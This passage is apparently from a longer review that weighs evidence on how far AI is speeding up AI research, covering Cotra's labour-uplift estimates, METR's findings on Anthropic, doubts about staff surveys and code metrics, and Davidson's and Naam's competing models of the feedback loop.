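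Her calculation starts with the two main sources of better models: more training compute and better algorithms, which get more out of the same compute. Suppose each used to add one unit of progress a year. To double the total from two to four while compute still adds one, algorithms have to add three, so they must improve three times as fast as before. If they had originally supplied two-thirds of all progress, they would need to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it.

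The next step is to work out how much labour that takes. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, so Cotra uses the Cobb-Douglas formula:

pace of algorithmic progress = labour^a × (experiment compute)^(1 − a)

Labour and compute are measured relative to what they would have been without AI's help. The exponent a sets how much labour matters. If labour and compute matter equally, a is 0.5. With no extra compute, making progress twice as fast then takes 2² = 4 times the labour, and making it three times as fast takes 3² = 9 times.

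Cotra then raises the estimate to perhaps 10, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. As the remaining ideas get harder to find, AI has to provide more and more labour to keep up the new pace. A tenfold uplift would be like giving every researcher ten days of work for each calendar day. She stresses that this is more than a tenfold increase in staff, since ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one.

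The answer changes a great deal with the exponent. This table shows the labour needed before any allowance for ideas getting harder to find:

| Labour exponent (a) | Algorithms improve 2 times as fast | 2.5 times | 3 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10 | 21 | 39 |
| 0.4 | 5.7 | 9.9 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 6.3 | 9 |
| 0.55 | 3.5 | 5.3 | 7.4 |
| 0.7 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 4.8 |

Tadepalli uses 0.55, from a model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. At that value, Anthropic would need 5.3 times the labour to make algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast with the same experiment compute. If it also had 2.5 times the experiment compute, it would need only 2.5 times the labour.

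The result depends just as much on the estimate of how much overall progress has sped up. When METR included all developers, it found that progress was only 1.4 times as fast. If algorithms used to supply half of the progress, they would then need to improve 1.8 times as fast, which takes 3.2 times the labour with an exponent of 0.5. A tenfold uplift is therefore only one of many values that fit METR's results.

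### What Anthropic's staff report

Cotra notes that her figure is close to informal reports from Anthropic's staff of an uplift of about 12 times from internal models. With an exponent of 0.5, 12 times the labour would make algorithms improve about 3.5 times as fast. If algorithms used to supply half of all progress, overall progress would be 2.2 times as fast, which is also close to METR's estimate.

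However, self-reports are weak support for such an uncertain calculation. The developers in METR's first trial thought AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a staff survey that Anthropic had used in its February risk report and concluded that the results were little evidence for or against risk. The sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and the wording could have influenced the answers. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no".

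A later survey, which reported a fourfold productivity gain from Mythos, raised similar doubts. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked Anthropic to publish the survey question and say how long respondents had spent answering it. The question's wording matters because Cotra's calculation needs the gain in valuable research, which can be much smaller than the gain in speed on particular tasks.

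Records of code don't depend on people's memory, but they are also imperfect evidence. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. METR researcher Kwa (2026) calculated that this would mean more than a twofold uplift from coding agents alone, under every economic model he tried. He assumed that each line was as good as before and no wordier, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

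That assumption is doubtful. Among the developers Demirer and colleagues studied, agents increased lines of code by a similar amount but increased releases far less. Research may not face the same delays as software releases, since a researcher can run an experiment without waiting for customers or a product team. But an eightfold increase in code could still mean a small increase in useful work.

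### Davidson's feedback loop

Even a large uplift today doesn't tell us whether progress will keep accelerating. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the process into three stages:

higher ECI → more AI research labour → more total research effort → higher ECI

1. **Better models provide more labour.** Davidson now thinks this happens much more readily than he used to. Research labour seems to have grown a lot while scores rose by only about two years' worth of normal progress.
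2. **More labour increases total research effort.** Here he has changed his mind only slightly, because extra researchers, human or AI, may end up waiting for compute to run their experiments.
3. **More research effort produces better models.** He thinks this stage is a little stronger than he had believed, because some of the recent acceleration seems to have come from progress becoming easier.

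If AI contributed little labour, something else must explain the acceleration. Either research produced more progress than expected, or inputs such as hiring and experiment compute also grew faster. Tadepalli argues for the second explanation.

Whether the loop speeds up depends largely on the second stage. The Cobb-Douglas formula has no ceiling, so enough labour can always make up for a shortage of compute. A more cautious formula allows for a limit. If labour and compute matter equally at first, and AI multiplies labour by L without adding any compute, then:

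pace of algorithmic progress = (½ × L^((σ − 1)/σ) + ½)^(σ/(σ − 1))

As in the estimates for software companies, σ measures how easily one input can replace the other, and a σ of 1 gives the Cobb-Douglas formula.

| Elasticity (σ) | Pace with 10 times the labour | Pace with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 2.5 | 8 |
| 1 | 3.2 | no ceiling |

When σ is 0.5, algorithms can improve at most twice as fast as before. If they used to supply half of all progress, the overall pace could rise to at most 1.5 times its earlier rate. That is below METR's main estimate but above its estimate of 1.4 using models from all developers, so such a severe bottleneck is unlikely but possible. When σ is 0.75, compute barely holds back a doubling of the overall pace but would become a serious limit later.

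This second possibility is close to what Davidson finds plausible. He thinks METR's results count against the most extreme view, that extra labour hardly helps unless compute also grows faster. They don't test the view that compute will cap progress at several times today's pace. Some algorithms may also work only in very large training runs, and researchers couldn't discover those without more training compute, however fast they worked.

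METR saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck over the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident, and Anthropic redacted its analysis of several specific bottlenecks. Davidson concludes that the loop may or may not accelerate. In an earlier version of the post, he added that fully automating AI research would make progress two to three times as fast even if the loop didn't accelerate.

Lifland and colleagues, who forecast AI progress at the AI Futures Project, reacted more strongly. They calculated that an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 times was five months ahead of their scenario *AI 2027*. They all now expect AI to be able to replace a company's human researchers in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. In August, the most bullish of them gave this only a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

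### Naam's case against a runaway loop

Six weeks before METR's report, Naam argued in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026) that the feedback loop was far too weak for this. He estimates that it would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong just to sustain itself. He accepts that AI already helps to improve itself and is superhuman at some narrow tasks, and he still expects progress to be very rapid compared with almost any other technology.

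He argued that real research is harder than benchmarks, so high scores exaggerate how much of a researcher's work AI can do. He also argued that progress increases much less than the amount of work AI does. In his view, ideas get harder to find and companies need exponentially more resources to keep improving models at the same pace, so they may need AI's help just to avoid slowing down. He saw no sign of a runaway acceleration in the data, and thought OpenAI's internal figures showed that each new model was contributing little.

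METR's findings are the strongest evidence against Naam's claim about acceleration. They cover unreleased models that Naam couldn't have seen, and even METR's lower estimates suggest some increase in Anthropic's pace. But Naam relied partly on data from OpenAI, and Anthropic may have sped up while OpenAI didn't. The record score on the public index still shows no second acceleration. If Anthropic keeps up its recent pace now that it has reached the front, that record should start to rise faster too.

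Naam's point about resources is stronger. Cotra also assumes that ideas get harder to find, but she concludes that if progress doubled anyway, AI must be contributing a great deal. This follows only if other inputs grew no faster than before. If Anthropic also expanded its experiments, as Tadepalli suspects, some of the acceleration came from the extra resources that Naam says are necessary.

METR's results do little to weaken Naam's argument that real research is harder than benchmarks, because those results also come mostly from well-specified tasks. Kinniment and colleagues later found that public models are rapidly getting better at skills relevant to AI research. This is some evidence against that argument, but those skills are also getting harder to measure.

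A simple model, cruder than Naam's, helps to compare his estimate of the loop with METR's. Suppose every gain in capability lets AI do enough extra research to produce a further gain k times as large. An initial gain of 1 then grows to:

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1 / (1 − k)

If k is 0.2, the total is 1.25, so AI makes progress 25% faster, but further gains soon become negligible. The loop sustains itself only if k reaches 1. If it would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself, k is between 0.1 and 0.2, and progress would be only 1.1 to 1.25 times as fast.

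If AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast, k is about 0.41, and the loop would need to be about 2.4 times as strong to sustain itself. If overall progress is only 1.4 times as fast and AI causes 80% of the increase, k is about 0.24, and the loop would need to be about four times as strong. On either figure, Naam underestimated the loop's strength but was right that it couldn't yet sustain itself.

These values could be too high, because a sudden increase in research labour brings a burst of progress that fades as the easiest ideas run out. They could also soon be outdated. Mowshowitz writes that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. That range is close to what Naam's estimate implies and well below what METR found.
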